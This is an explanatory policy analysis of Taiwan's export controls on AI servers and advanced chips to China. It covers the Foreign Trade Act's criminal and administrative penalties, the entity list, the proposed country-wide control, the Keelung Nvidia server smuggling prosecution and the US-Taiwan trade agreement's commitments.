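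Listing a product does not by itself make it a crime to export it to China without a permit. Under the 2025 revision, for example, Taiwanese companies have needed a permit since February 2026 to export the quantum computers on the list. But quantum computers are not among the 12 categories for which China is a restricted region, so sending one there without a permit would still be an administrative offence.

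### Where the gap lies

An AI server can thus be exported without criminal liability in two cases. It may not be an SHTC, as with a B300 server that falls outside the computer category and goes to a buyer who raises no suspicion. Or it may need a permit, as the H200 server does, but go to a country that is not a restricted region for computers. The table shows how the Act appears to apply when an exporter has no permit.

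| Shipment without a Taiwanese permit | Is it an SHTC? | Consequence under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Etcher on the control list to China | Yes | Crime |
| Computer on the control list to Iran | Yes | Crime |
| H200 server to an unlisted buyer in China | Probably, through the computer category | Administrative penalty |
| B300 server to an unlisted buyer in China | Probably not, unless the deal has warning signs | Probably none |
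| B300 server to Huawei | Yes, because of the buyer | Administrative penalty |

The last row involves Huawei, which is on the entity list. The list only determines whether a sale needs a permit. It does not make China a restricted region for servers, so on this reading even an unpermitted server sale to a listed Chinese company falls under the administrative article.

This explains Chung's complaint in June that chip smugglers faced only a fine. It also fits Bloomberg's report that prosecutors had to rely on other laws. Forging a document is a crime wherever the goods are going, but the crime in Article 27 applies only when the destination is restricted.

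The warning signs concern nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, so a Chinese company that wants servers to run a chatbot may show none of them. If officials did find a warning sign, the exporter would need a permit, but exporting without one would again bring only an administrative penalty.

### A ministry notice or a vote

Kung's October plan would put AI servers and advanced chips on the control list. To cover the B300, the ministry would need an entry based on a measure other than 64-bit speed, such as the American TPP. To make unpermitted exports to China a crime, it would also have to add the same goods to China's entry among the restricted regions. Kung spoke of prosecutions, so the plan presumably includes both changes.

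Article 13 lets the ministry designate controlled goods and regions by notice, and Article 27 applies to the regions it has announced. According to Sputnik's *台灣討論擴大先進半導體對中國大陸出口管制* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Taiwanese press reports, the trade administration said before the November hearing that the Act already authorised the ministry to announce controlled goods and areas. It also said that it respected the legislature's right to amend the law.

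When Kung spoke in June of amending the relevant laws, he may have meant ministerial rules as well, since Taiwanese politicians often use "amending the law" (修法) loosely. He may also have wanted to keep open the possibility of heavier penalties, which the ministry cannot introduce by itself. The legislature last changed the wording of Article 27 in December 2019. Kung also mentioned the need to consult other ministries. Article 4 of the Act requires this whenever a matter falls within another ministry's powers, so the need for consultation doesn't mean that a vote is necessary.

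Under Article 5 of the Act, the ministry can ask the cabinet to approve a ban or controls on trade with a particular country for national security reasons. The government must then send the measure to the legislature within a month for ratification. Article 6 allows emergency measures with the same ratification step. These powers would suit the government poorly because the opposition parties hold a majority in the legislature. Even if the legislature ratified a measure, breaches would carry administrative penalties under Article 28, not the criminal ones the government wants.

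Supporters of a new statute worry instead that the ministry may not use the power it has. The Economic Democracy Union, a civic group, had held three press conferences on chip smuggling by late June. At one, covered by Newtalk in *綠委偕民團再批經部未處理晶片走私制度漏洞* (2026), the group and Chung criticised four successive heads of the trade administration since 2016 for leaving the gap open. A control written into the Act would bind future ministers, who could otherwise narrow the ministry's notice.

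Chung's comparison with endangered wildlife is inexact, because the Foreign Trade Act itself imposes only administrative penalties for violating Article 13-1, which bans unpermitted exports of protected species. A chip article copied from Article 13-1 would need its own penalty clause to make smuggling a crime, and the November bill contains one.

Article 13 also covers strategic goods that pass through Taiwan, or sit in a bonded warehouse or free trade zone there, on their way to a restricted region. These goods need permission, and the ministry can have customs detain them if the owner has none. This power currently covers an etcher bound for China but not an AI server. If a notice widened China's entry to include AI servers, customs could also stop a server that a company had built in another country and was sending to China through Taiwan.

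The ministry would still have to decide how to handle permit applications. Officials now ask whether the goods might contribute to the spread of weapons, and the trade administration said in 2025 that it would grant permits where there was no such risk. A Chinese online retailer that wanted H200 chips for product recommendations might well get a permit. If Taiwan wants to match the US presumption of denial for direct shipments, it will have to give officials another ground for refusing permits.

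## From blacklisted companies to every buyer in China

Before the AI chip plan, Taiwan's main step against China's chip industry was to blacklist individual companies. On 10 June 2025 the International Trade Administration added 601 companies, organisations and people to its entity list, including Huawei and SMIC. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese rivals to Nvidia's AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes processors for Huawei.

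### The listing of June 2025

The trade administration did not announce the change at first. Huawei and SMIC were on the list on its website on Saturday 14 June, the Taipei Times reported, and the ministry issued a statement the next day. The new entries came from Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar and China and brought the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). The list also includes the Taliban and al-Qaeda.

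The ministry said it was acting to protect national security and prevent the spread of weapons, and that it had mainly followed the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries. The Diplomat's *Silicon Statecraft Alignment* (2025) points out that the ministry called the update routine and did not mention the United States. But the Security Council has never sanctioned Huawei or SMIC, and the United States had listed Huawei in May 2019 and SMIC in December 2020, so for these two companies "friendly countries" must largely have meant the United States.

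Two other reports support that reading. Export Compliance Daily's *Taiwan Adds Huawei, SMIC, Hundreds More to Its Entity List* (2025) says that in May 2025 Taiwan told BIS in public comments that it would extend its export controls on semiconductors and was willing to work more closely with the United States. A year later, Bloomberg's story in the Taipei Times said that Washington had been telling Taipei for years that Huawei was helping the Chinese military, and that President William Lai's government had now reached the same conclusion itself. Beijing protested against the listing.

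### What a listing requires of an exporter

A Taiwanese company needs an SHTC export permit to ship anything to a listed party, even goods that are not on a control list, and customs officers will not release the goods without one. According to The Diplomat, Taiwanese firms may now need a permit to sell Huawei products they could once sell it freely, such as circuit boards, special chemicals, optical lenses and even USB drives.

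The duty also applies when someone else places the order but the listed company is the final user. For example, a Taiwanese circuit board maker needs a permit to sell to a trading company in Shenzhen if it knows the trader is buying for Huawei, even though the trader is not on any list. Exporters therefore have to find out what their customers will do with the goods, and the trade administration reminded companies of this duty when it announced the update.

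These checks had caused few problems while the list was narrow. But Huawei and SMIC are large customers with many suppliers, and The Diplomat asked how officials would enforce such a broad requirement across thousands of firms and who would help the smaller ones.

Taiwan lists subsidiaries by name. The June 2025 update included Huawei units in Japan, Russia and Germany. An unlisted subsidiary can presumably still buy goods without a permit, unless the exporter knows that they are meant for a listed affiliate. A company with hundreds of subsidiaries could therefore buy through an unlisted one or set up a new one.

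### What changed in practice

The listing made little difference to sales of the most advanced chips. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei, then its second-largest customer, in 2020, when the United States extended the FDPR to cover those sales. American law already covered advanced chips for SMIC too.

The listing mattered more for goods and services outside American control. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that several Taiwanese companies were helping Huawei build infrastructure for a little-known network of chip plants across southern China. Within days of the listing, the Taipei Times predicted that it would at least partly cut off the two companies' access to Taiwanese plant construction technology, materials and equipment. It is hard to know how much trade has stopped.

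The Diplomat argued that putting Huawei on Taiwan's own list also changed who was politically responsible for diverted chips. When TSMC answered only to American rules, a diverted chip was mainly a matter between the company and the US authorities. After the listing, Washington could also blame the Taiwanese government if advanced chips kept reaching Huawei.

A listed company can still get chips if an unlisted company orders them. In late 2024 the research firm TechInsights reported that chips TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese company, seemed to have ended up inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. TSMC told the US authorities and suspended shipments to Sophgo. The US Commerce Department added Sophgo to its entity list only in January 2025, after the chips had shipped. Listing Huawei in Taiwan probably would not have stopped the orders either, because TSMC would have needed a permit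 only if it had known or suspected that Huawei was the final user.

### The list a year later

The trade administration added 279 entities to its list in September 2025 and 213 in December, and issued another update around 1 April 2026. On 9 June 2026 it added 265 and removed 13. According to the trade administration, the list then held more than 11,480 entities and people, about 6% more than a year earlier. The new entries are in Iran, Russia, Mexico, Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates, among other countries.

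This release went out at 17:26 on the day Bloomberg reported on the AI chip proposal, but it does not appear to be a response to that report. Several ministries meet regularly to review the list, and the trade administration had published a new version about every three months over the previous year.

The update added names to the blacklist, so a Chinese cloud company that was on no list on 8 June could still buy the same servers from Taiwan on 10 June. The proposal would add products to the export controls, so that company's supplier would need a permit to sell it those servers.

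### The proposed scope

Under the proposal, a Taiwanese exporter would first check whether its product is a controlled AI chip or server, and then whether it is going to China. The buyer's identity would matter only when officials decided whether to grant a permit.

Bloomberg's sources said the proposal would cover all customers in China. Taken literally, that includes buyers unlikely to be blacklisted, such as a university hospital, an American carmaker's Chinese subsidiary or a Taiwanese-owned factory in Kunshan. Taiwanese firms would also need permits to send sufficiently powerful chips to China for assembly.

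The controls would cover AI servers and advanced chips, probably those above a performance threshold. Taiwan would probably define a controlled server by the chips inside it, as the United States does, because exporters can look up a chip's performance in the maker's data sheet.

In 2025 Taiwan similarly restricted AI chip exports to South Africa during a dispute over the location of its de facto embassy there, but withdrew the measure two days later. The foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to use semiconductors as a weapon but would respond if others harmed its interests. A control on China would be much harder to withdraw if Taiwan had promised it to the United States as part of a trade deal.

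### Four open questions

Taiwan's exact threshold would matter mainly for older and weaker chips, because the newest AI chips are far above the American limits. Nvidia's L40, a data-centre processor from 2022, has a TPP of about 2,900. It would not need a permit if Taiwan copied only the upper American limit of 4,800, but it would if Taiwan also copied the lower part of the American entry, which starts at a TPP of 1,600 for chips of its density.

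It is unclear how closely the ART requires Taiwan's measures to align with the American ones, a question Yee (2026) raises in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*. The American rules are sometimes unclear too. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, pressed BIS to confirm that its 2025 rule for contract chipmakers was still in force.

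**Hong Kong and Macau.** American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China and also require a licence for AI chips to Macau. Taiwan has dealt with both territories under a separate statute since 1997, so a notice that named only "mainland China" might leave them out. Neither Kung nor the Bloomberg reports said whether the plan would cover them, which matters because eight of the servers in the Keelung case allegedly reached China through Hong Kong.

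The ministry wants to keep Taiwan from becoming a loophole for transshipment, Chuang reported. In July 2026, the legislature's legal bureau, which advises lawmakers on bills, recommended applying controls at an earlier stage to stop companies from rerouting strategic goods, according to 台灣大紀元. To prevent rerouting through third countries, Taiwan could check the declared final user more thoroughly before a server leaves, require foreign buyers to ask for Taiwanese approval before they resell it, or apply the controls to Chinese-owned companies wherever they are based. The ministry has not said whether it will do any of these.

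"Control" could mean anything from a registration system to a ban, depending on how officials grant permits. If they approved most civilian buyers, the rule would mainly give Taiwan a record of who buys its servers and a way to prosecute sellers who bypass the permit process. If they refused most permits, legal sales would nearly stop. That would happen if Taipei copied the American presumption of denial for direct shipments. Officials could also treat groups of buyers differently, for example by approving Taiwanese-owned factories more easily than Chinese cloud companies.

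### Five shipments under the two designs

The table applies both the December 2026 rules and the plan to five possible shipments from Taiwan. The server holds B300 processors, which the plan would almost certainly cover. The weaker chip is the H20, which falls just below the American limits. Of the buyers, only Huawei is on Taiwan's entity list. "Inferred" marks results that follow from the law's wording or from press reports but that no official has confirmed.

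| Shipment | Entity list, as in December 2026 | Country-wide plan |
|---|---|---|
| Server to Huawei | Permit needed | Permit needed because of both the buyer and the product (inferred) |
| Server to a Chinese cloud company | Probably no permit (inferred) | Permit needed |
| Server to a Hong Kong trader | Probably no permit, unless the final user is listed (inferred) | Undecided; a permit if Hong Kong counts as China or servers join the main control list (inferred) |
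| Server to a Japanese buyer who resells it to China | Probably no permit, unless the exporter knows that the final user is listed (inferred) | Depends on the type of list and on what the exporter knows (inferred) |
| H20 to a Chinese company | Probably no permit (inferred) | Probably no permit if Taiwan copies the American limits (inferred) |

How the rule would affect shipments to Hong Kong and Japan depends on which control list the ministry uses. If it added AI servers to Taiwan's main list, exporters would normally need a permit even to ship them to Japan or the United States. The ministry could avoid this by creating a separate list for China, as the law professor Ching-Fu Lin suggested at the November hearing. A separate list would mean less paperwork for honest exporters, but Taiwan would have no permit file on a server that was shipped to Japan and then disappeared.

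With either list, the Japanese case depends on what the Taiwanese exporter knew. If it arranged the sale to get the server to China, prosecutors could argue that China was the real destination. If the Japanese buyer decided a year later to resell the server, the exporter had done nothing wrong. Japanese export law and the FDPR would apply to the resale, but Taiwan would have little power over a server that had already left.

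The last row would be different if the buyer were Huawei, because a Taiwanese company already needs a permit to send Huawei an H20 or any other product, however weak. The plan would cover every buyer in China but only a few goods, so Taiwan would still have reason to keep its entity list, which covers all goods sent to a small number of buyers. Nothing in the reports suggests that Taiwan intends to drop the list.

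### The case for naming companies

Governments use entity lists partly to limit the damage to ordinary trade. Silverado, an American think tank, compares the method to a scalpel. When a government can identify the threat precisely, it tells companies in advance whom to avoid, and trade with everyone else continues. A company that deals with a listed party anyway had clear notice, so the government has a strong case for penalizing it.

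An entity list works well for common products. No government could sensibly require a permit for every circuit board or bottle of solvent sent to China, and most buyers use them for harmless purposes. Huawei's identity is the only reason to treat its orders differently. The list also lets Taiwan respond to what a company has done, such as supplying the military, without judging a whole country.

Clear notice is less useful against smugglers who hide the buyer, for example by leaving Huawei's name off the invoice. If an AI server reaches China through two trading companies, prosecutors relying on the entity list have to show that it was meant for a listed party and that the seller knew this. They may trace the server to a warehouse in Shenzhen and still not know who uses it.

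### The case for covering the whole country

Under a country-wide control, they would only need to show that the seller had sent a controlled server to China without a permit. A newly founded company in Shenzhen would have no advantage over Huawei, because the seller would need a permit to supply either.

The argument is already familiar from the American debate about chipmaking machines. In testimony prepared for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, said that Washington should list more affiliates of China's leading chip companies, but that measures against named companies could not alone keep up with China's rapid expansion and complex corporate structures. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, recommended controls based on what a machine can do, a presumption of denial for the whole country, and limits on servicing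 machines already in China.

Their proposals concern lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. These machines are very large, and their makers usually install and service them, so a supplier has a fair idea of where each one is. An AI server fits on a pallet, and a trader can sell it several times before anyone switches it on. The difficulty with named buyers should therefore be greater for AI servers than for lithography machines. A server's Taiwanese manufacturer also cannot cut off maintenance as easily if the server ends up with the wrong customer, so a permit rule has to rely more on checks before shipment.

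A country-wide rule would help less with servers that go through other countries, as most of those in the Keelung case allegedly did. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the sellers knew, unless Taiwan also adopted a rule on third countries.

### Whether to copy the American entity list

The two designs cover different goods, so the quality of the entity list would still matter if Taiwan adopted the plan. Wang Tsai-yi of the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology (DSET), a Taiwanese think tank, compared Taiwan's list with the American one in an August 2026 report. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) puts the overlap at 60.79% in 2022 and more than 70% since then. Both governments had added 1,204 of the same entities since 2018, 82% of them Chinese or Russian.

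Wang argued that Taiwan should review the companies Washington listed before 2022 and decide which to add, instead of automatically copying every American decision. The gaps in Taiwan's list are among these older listings. It omits, for example, Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese memory chipmaker that the United States listed in 2018. A Taiwanese company that supplies Fujian Jinhua can break American rules without needing a Taiwanese permit for most goods, which leaves the authorities in Taipei little basis for stopping the shipment.

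Automatic copying would be simpler and leave fewer such gaps. Officials would also not have to justify each Chinese name separately, which might make the decisions less controversial at home. But the United States lists companies for many reasons, including human rights abuses and the building of artificial islands in the South China Sea. Taiwan's trade administration presents its own list as a measure against the spread of weapons, so it would have to explain how some of the American entries fit that purpose or change the purpose of its list.

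Fujian Jinhua shows why a review might not be a formality. When the US Commerce Department listed the company, it said Jinhua's new production threatened American suppliers of memory chips for military systems. American prosecutors also accused Jinhua of stealing trade secrets from the US memory maker Micron with help from UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020, but an American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. Taiwan might still decide that Jinhua is a security risk, but it would have to weigh the acquittal and whether it shares the American economic interest in protecting those suppliers.

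If the AI chip plan took effect, a Taiwanese company would need a permit to sell Jinhua a B300 server, whether or not Jinhua was on the entity list. Sales of the 12 categories of chipmaking equipment already require one. But Taiwanese suppliers could still sell Jinhua most chemicals, spare parts and construction services for its plants without a permit.

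## What would become a crime, and the penalties

If the ministry added AI servers to the goods for which China is a restricted region, anyone who shipped one there without a permit could go to prison for up to five years. Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act already contains the offence, so the government does not have to write a new one.

### The offence in Article 27

The Ministry of Economic Affairs' text of the Act makes three kinds of conduct criminal. The first is exporting strategic goods to a restricted region without permission. The second is obtaining Taiwanese import papers for such goods and diverting them to a restricted region before they reach Taiwan. The third is importing the goods properly and then using them, without permission, to produce or develop weapons such as missiles.

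Kung's plan is about exports made without a permit, but it would also extend the offence of diverting goods on their way to Taiwan to cover AI servers bound for China, because that offence depends on the same restricted regions. The weapons offence applies regardless of region, so a person who imported a listed server for a Taiwanese data centre and then passed it to a Chinese missile laboratory could already face prison. Lai Chung-chiang, head of the Economic Democracy Union, told the Taipei Times that prosecutors had to prove the seller knowingly intended the chips for weapons development.

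Article 27 mentions neither intent nor carelessness, and under Taiwan's Criminal Code carelessness is a crime only where a statute says so. Prosecutors would therefore have to show that the defendant acted intentionally. A seller who foresaw that the server would go to China without a permit, and accepted that, would meet this standard. A freight agent who honestly believed the crate held ordinary office computers would not be guilty, while a dealer who suspected the truth and shipped anyway might be. Not knowing about the permit requirement is normally no defence, though a judge may reduce the sentence for it. American prosecutors have to prove more, because a criminal conviction there requires a wilful violation, which usually means that the seller knew the conduct was unlawful.

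Under the Criminal Code, attempts are also punishable only where a statute provides for it, and Article 27 does not mention them. If customs officers stopped a server at the port, the sender might therefore escape conviction under this article, unless the court decided that the export had already taken place.

The maximum prison sentence is five years, and there is no minimum. A court can instead order detention of less than 60 days or a fine of up to NT$3 million (about $92,500, according to Tom's Hardware), and it can add the fine to a prison term. Under the general sentencing rules, a judge can let someone sentenced to six months or less for such an offence pay money instead of serving the time. In the United States, an export crime can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Japan's maximum is ten years, according to Lai.

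### Companies, managers and the right to trade

The Act treats the people who arrange an illegal export differently from the company they work for. The table shows the penalties for shipping strategic goods without a permit.

| | To a restricted region | To any other destination |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Up to five years in prison, or detention, or a fine of up to NT$3 million, or a fine on top of either | No criminal penalty |
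| The company | Criminal fine of up to NT$3 million | Administrative fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, or one of the measures below |
| Right to import and export | Suspension for one month to one year, or loss of registration | The same measures, as an alternative to the fine |

A manager who ordered or knowingly approved the shipment could go to prison, as could the employee who filled in the forms. The Act has no separate offence for managers who only failed to supervise their staff, but the company can be fined whenever a representative, employee or agent commits the crime in the course of its business.

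Taiwanese courts addressed this kind of liability in the case of GigaIPC, a computer company that the Gigabyte group founded in 2018. One of its sales managers handled foreign customers and could approve orders of up to 100 units without further approval. Prosecutors brought a case under the Foreign Trade Act over events in December 2018, and the Taipei District Court ruled on the company's part in January 2023. Both sides appealed, and Taiwan's High Court dismissed both appeals. It held that a company in this business had a duty to set up export control procedures, train its staff and check its own exports to prevent employees from breaking the rules. A server maker that leaves such decisions to its sales department would run the same risk if AI servers were listed.

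The maximum fine of NT$3 million is low compared with the gains from this trade. In the Keelung case, the alleged gain was about $287,000 for each server that reached China, roughly three times the maximum fine. But if an offender gained more than the maximum fine, the Criminal Code lets a court raise the fine up to the amount of the gain. Courts can also confiscate the proceeds of a crime.

Taiwan used to punish companies even more lightly. *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012) lists the earlier maximum fines as NT$1.5 million for exports to a restricted region and NT$300,000 for other destinations. The legislature raised both to NT$3 million in December 2019. Moving AI servers into the criminal category would therefore keep the company's current maximum fine for a listed product, and the main change would be that its employees could go to prison.

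Losing the right to trade could cost a large exporter far more than the fine. Once a criminal violation is established, the trade administration has to suspend the company's imports and exports or cancel its registration. For other destinations, it can choose to impose only a fine. A company whose registration is cancelled cannot register again for two years. A suspended company may still complete deals it made before the suspension if the trade administration verifies them. It can also object to the penalty. The administration has to answer within 20 days, and the company can then appeal and go to court.

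### The Keelung case

In the case that the government's critics cite most often, prosecutors in Keelung asked the district court on 21 May 2026 to detain a man surnamed Yu and two others. Prosecutors suspected the three of using false export declarations to resell Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips to China, Hong Kong and Macau, the Central News Agency reported. The trade administration warned exporters the same day that false papers could lead to forgery charges, and that breaking Taiwan's own rules on strategic goods could lead to administrative or criminal penalties.

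The Straits Times reported in June that the prosecutors' press release did not mention Japan or their suspicion that the defendants had already sent at least one batch of servers through Japan to Hong Kong. The August indictment described eight servers that had taken this route, probably the same batch.

The "Super Micro raid" in the October headline of Tom's Hardware was part of this investigation and took place on 29 June. Keelung prosecutors searched Super Micro's Asia-Pacific headquarters in Taiwan, its distributor Albatron and the data centre operator Chief Telecom, and questioned six people, according to *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* (王, 2026). They were looking for evidence that people at these companies had helped to resell the servers with false documents. The court ordered two Super Micro employees detained and released two others on bail. *Taiwan detains super micro workers in China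 smuggling probe* (2026) reported that an Albatron manager was also detained.

Super Micro objected to the word "raid". In an open letter on 1 July, the company said it was not a target, had been helping the Taiwanese authorities for several months, and had given investigators access to employees' devices. It had also put all four employees on leave. Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026) reported the denial the next day. The disagreement may be mostly about the word, since prosecutors can search the offices of a company that is not a suspect, with its cooperation.

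A third round of searches in July led to the detention of a manager surnamed Chang at Nvidia's Taiwan branch. He was the seventh person in custody, according to TVBS's *輝達晶片伺服器銷中案第3波搜索 輝達經理遭收押* (2026).

The indictment of 24 August centres on a Taiwanese company called Feihu (飛虎科技). Nvidia allows only approved buyers to purchase servers containing its chips and forbids them to resell. *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026) reports that Feihu allegedly got around these rules by taking control of a company in Japan in February 2025, to use as a stopover, and obtaining approved status. When it learned that a customer wanted servers, it and its partners allegedly planned the exports in July.

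Feihu told its suppliers that it would use the servers in Taiwan. The machine room at Chief Telecom did not have enough power or bandwidth for 130 of them, and prosecutors say the defendants knew this and concealed it. Chang allegedly told senior people at Nvidia by email that he had completed the required check and asked them to approve the order. Prosecutors also accuse him of hiding that Feihu lacked the money to pay and that the funds came from a Chinese company. Super Micro then agreed to sell the 130 servers and deliver them in three stages.

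During the second stage, a Super Micro sales manager surnamed Wang hinted to a colleague surnamed Lin that he knew the servers were going to China. Lin, who had handled the order, allegedly gave him a share of the profits to keep him quiet. By then Feihu had resold nearly 74 servers, for a total gain of $21.2 million.

Customs officers stopped the last 56 servers as they were about to leave for Japan, on their way to China. The officers had noticed something unusual and asked for an SHTC export permit, according to 葉 (2026) in *快訊／海削6.8億！74台輝達B300走私中國 檢起訴9人最重求刑6年*. Officials evidently thought B300 servers could count as strategic goods, even though the servers' published speeds suggest they fall outside Taiwan's computer category. The officers may have had another entry on the control list in mind or seen warning signs in the deal itself. In either case, Article 27's export offence would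 not have applied, because neither Japan nor China was a restricted region for computers.

Some reports count eight defendants and others nine. Prosecutors charged eight people with breach of trust and falsifying documents over the exports. They also charged Lin and two others under the Securities and Exchange Act with looting Albatron, which allegedly paid NT$39.2 million against four invoices for services that nobody provided. Some people face both sets of charges, so the total is nine. 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026) reports that the head of one company was still wanted.

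Prosecutors asked for five years each for Chang, Lin, Wang and a fourth man over the exports, three years for two others, and 18 months for Yu. They sought another six years for Lin over Albatron's money, the longest term in the case and one unrelated to where the servers went. They recommended leniency for two defendants who had confessed. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) quotes Nvidia as saying it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro attributed the arrest of its two former employees to its own cooperation.

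The investigation continued after the indictment. In September, 三立新聞網's *輝達、美超微台灣高層涉盜賣高階伺服器 中國背後主導3藏鏡人現形* (2026) named the Chinese buyers as a company called Leading and the Shanghai firm Yuanxi (上海元浠), and said investigators were looking into possible involvement by Chinese officials. In November, foreign media reported that Nvidia had privately asked Taiwanese politicians and officials for help. 陳 reported on 16 November that the Keelung prosecutors said they knew nothing about this. No verdict had been reported by then.

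### What prosecutors have to prove now, and after a listing

None of the charges in Keelung is an export offence. To prove breach of trust, prosecutors must show that a person managing an employer's or client's affairs violated their duty in order to gain unlawfully or do harm, and that the employer or client suffered damage. That is why so much of their case concerns emails, power supplies and bonuses. For the document charges, they must show that a document was false or forged, that the accused knew it was false, and that it risked harming the public or another person.

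This approach works only if the sellers deceived somebody. Suppose an owner sold ten B300 servers to a Taiwanese trader without restricting resale, and the trader described them correctly on the customs form and shipped them to an ordinary company in Shanghai. The trader would have broken American law, but Taiwanese prosecutors would have no obvious charge to bring, because the trader had not betrayed an employer or signed a false document. Under the proposed listing, the shipment itself would be a crime, and the accurate customs form would be the main evidence.

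| What must be proved | Charges in the Keelung case | Article 27 after a listing |
|---|---|---|
| The goods | No legal category needed | The server is a listed product for which China is a restricted region |
| The destination | Matters mainly because the defendants hid it | China |
| The permit | Not part of the offence | The exporter had none for this shipment |
| A false document | Yes, for the document charges | No |
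| Disloyalty and damage to an employer or client | Yes, for breach of trust | No |
| State of mind | Knew that the paper was false, or broke a duty in order to gain or do harm | Knew, or accepted, that the server was going to China without a permit |
| Guilt of the company | A company cannot commit these offences | The company can be fined for its employees' crime |
| Maximum prison term for one offence | Five years | Five years |

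Prosecutors are already seeking the five-year maximum for four of the Keelung defendants. Listing AI servers would keep that maximum but let prosecutors seek it with less evidence, and let them charge people whose paperwork was truthful. Only the DPP legislators' bill would raise the maximum.

How much the listing would have helped prosecutors in the Keelung case depends on the route the servers took. For the 16 that allegedly went straight to China, prosecutors would have needed little more than a technical classification, the shipping records, proof that there was no permit, and evidence that the defendants knew what they were sending and where. For the 58 that went through other countries, the Chinese funding for the order and the company in Japan would be useful evidence that the sellers intended them for China from the start. The last 56 never left Taiwan, and Article 27 has no attempt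 offence, which might have ruled out a conviction for them. Prosecutors would probably have kept the document charges for those servers.

A listing would also give smugglers a reason to use false information to apply for genuine permits. If AI servers needed a permit for every destination, Feihu could have applied to send its machines to a real company in Indonesia. Prosecutors would then have to persuade the court that a permit for an Indonesian customer did not authorise a shipment meant for Shanghai. If the court disagreed, the Act would provide only administrative penalties for obtaining a permit by fraud: a warning, a fine or a trading suspension of up to a year, and in serious cases loss of registration. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors would again have to rely on the law on false documents.

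The listing would not affect the Keelung defendants. Taiwanese courts can punish an act only if it was a crime when committed, so Article 27 would not cover shipments made before the rule took effect.

### The New Taipei case

On 6 October 2026, prosecutors in another city indicted ten people for allegedly reselling restricted military-grade chips, not AI chips, to Hong Kong for shipment to China, Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026) reported. Two American companies, Texas Instruments and Analog Devices, made the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts 10 for smuggling US military-grade chips to China*. The defendants allegedly used forged orders from a Taiwanese defence institute, passed the chips off as made in Taiwan, and supplied Chinese missile and radar programmes.

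The forged orders could support a charge of falsifying documents whatever the chips were for. If prosecutors also used the Foreign Trade Act, the weapons offence would fit better than the export offence, which has the same gap for unpermitted exports of military-grade chips to China as it has for AI servers. A company that imported American chips for a Taiwanese defence institute and diverted them to a Chinese missile programme would have changed both the declared user and the declared use. Article 27 makes that a crime if the chips were strategic goods and the company had no permission, even if the chips did not go to a restricted region.

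The same reasoning rarely works for AI servers. The weapons offence covers goods imported into Taiwan, but many AI servers are assembled there. Even for an imported server, prosecutors would have to show that the new owner used it to develop or produce weapons. A missile part has few other uses once it reaches a missile programme, whereas a Chinese cloud company can rent the same server to both a video app and a military laboratory, and the Taiwanese seller may never learn about either customer.

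## Why Taipei is considering the rule

Kung has publicly explained the plan mainly as a promise to the United States. "We have made quite some commitments in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade", he said in his October interview, according to Tom's Hardware. Smuggling is another reason, and President Lai's government has also become stricter about links between Taiwanese technology and the Chinese military. But the plan would restrict the industry Taiwan's economy depends on most, which gives officials a reason to move slowly.

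### What Taiwan promised Washington

The two sides signed the ART on 12 February 2026. It capped US tariffs on Taiwanese goods at 15%, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan signs trade deal with U.S. to cut tariffs, open markets* (2026). The ordinary customs duty counts towards the 15%. Importers would pay another 11% on a product with an ordinary duty of 4%, and nothing extra on one with an ordinary duty of 15% or more.

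The United States has no diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so the offices that stand in for embassies signed the agreement. Its full title begins *Agreement Between the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office*. The main export control commitments are in Article 5.2.

| Operative words | Bearing on the AI chip plan |
|---|---|
| "align with export controls in force" in the United States | A general duty to follow American rules |
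| "promulgate additional regulatory measures to prevent diversions of advanced semiconductors" and "advanced computing items" to "covered nations" | Supports listing AI chips and servers |
| align export control rules, "particularly with respect to the U.S. Foreign Direct Product Rule" | Supports copying the American product scope |
| "both administrative and criminal enforcement actions against export control violations and smuggling violations" | Supports prison terms for smugglers |
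| "initiate necessary legal reforms" to allow catch-all controls for national security | Would let officials require permits for unlisted goods |

The plan fits these commitments closely. American law defines the "covered nations" as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so the duty to prevent diversion applies to whole countries, while the entity list covers only named buyers. Taiwan also has a duty to enforce export controls through criminal cases, which is hard when shipping an AI server to China without a permit is at most an administrative offence.

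Article 5.2 is much less precise about how strict Taiwan's controls must be. It sets no performance threshold or deadline for AI chips, and it does not require Taiwan to refuse permits. Taipei could argue that stricter checks on final users also count as "additional regulatory measures". This may be why the two governments were still negotiating the details in June, four months after signing.

The catch-all commitment could eventually matter more than the control list. Taiwan's existing warning signs concern weapons of mass destruction. A catch-all rule based on general national security would also let officials stop a sale of servers to a Chinese cloud company, even if the servers fell below the listed threshold. Article 5.2 calls for "legal reforms" on catch-all controls but only "regulatory measures" against diversion. That difference could explain why Kung spoke in June of amending laws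 while his ministry later stressed the powers it already had.

### A promise that is not yet binding

The ART was not in force in December 2026. It takes effect the day after both sides have confirmed in writing that they have completed their internal procedures, and Taiwan's cabinet had not yet sent the text to the legislature. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said on 26 November that the cabinet would send it once the United States had finished a tariff investigation, Newtalk reported. Approval is uncertain because the opposition holds a majority in the legislature.

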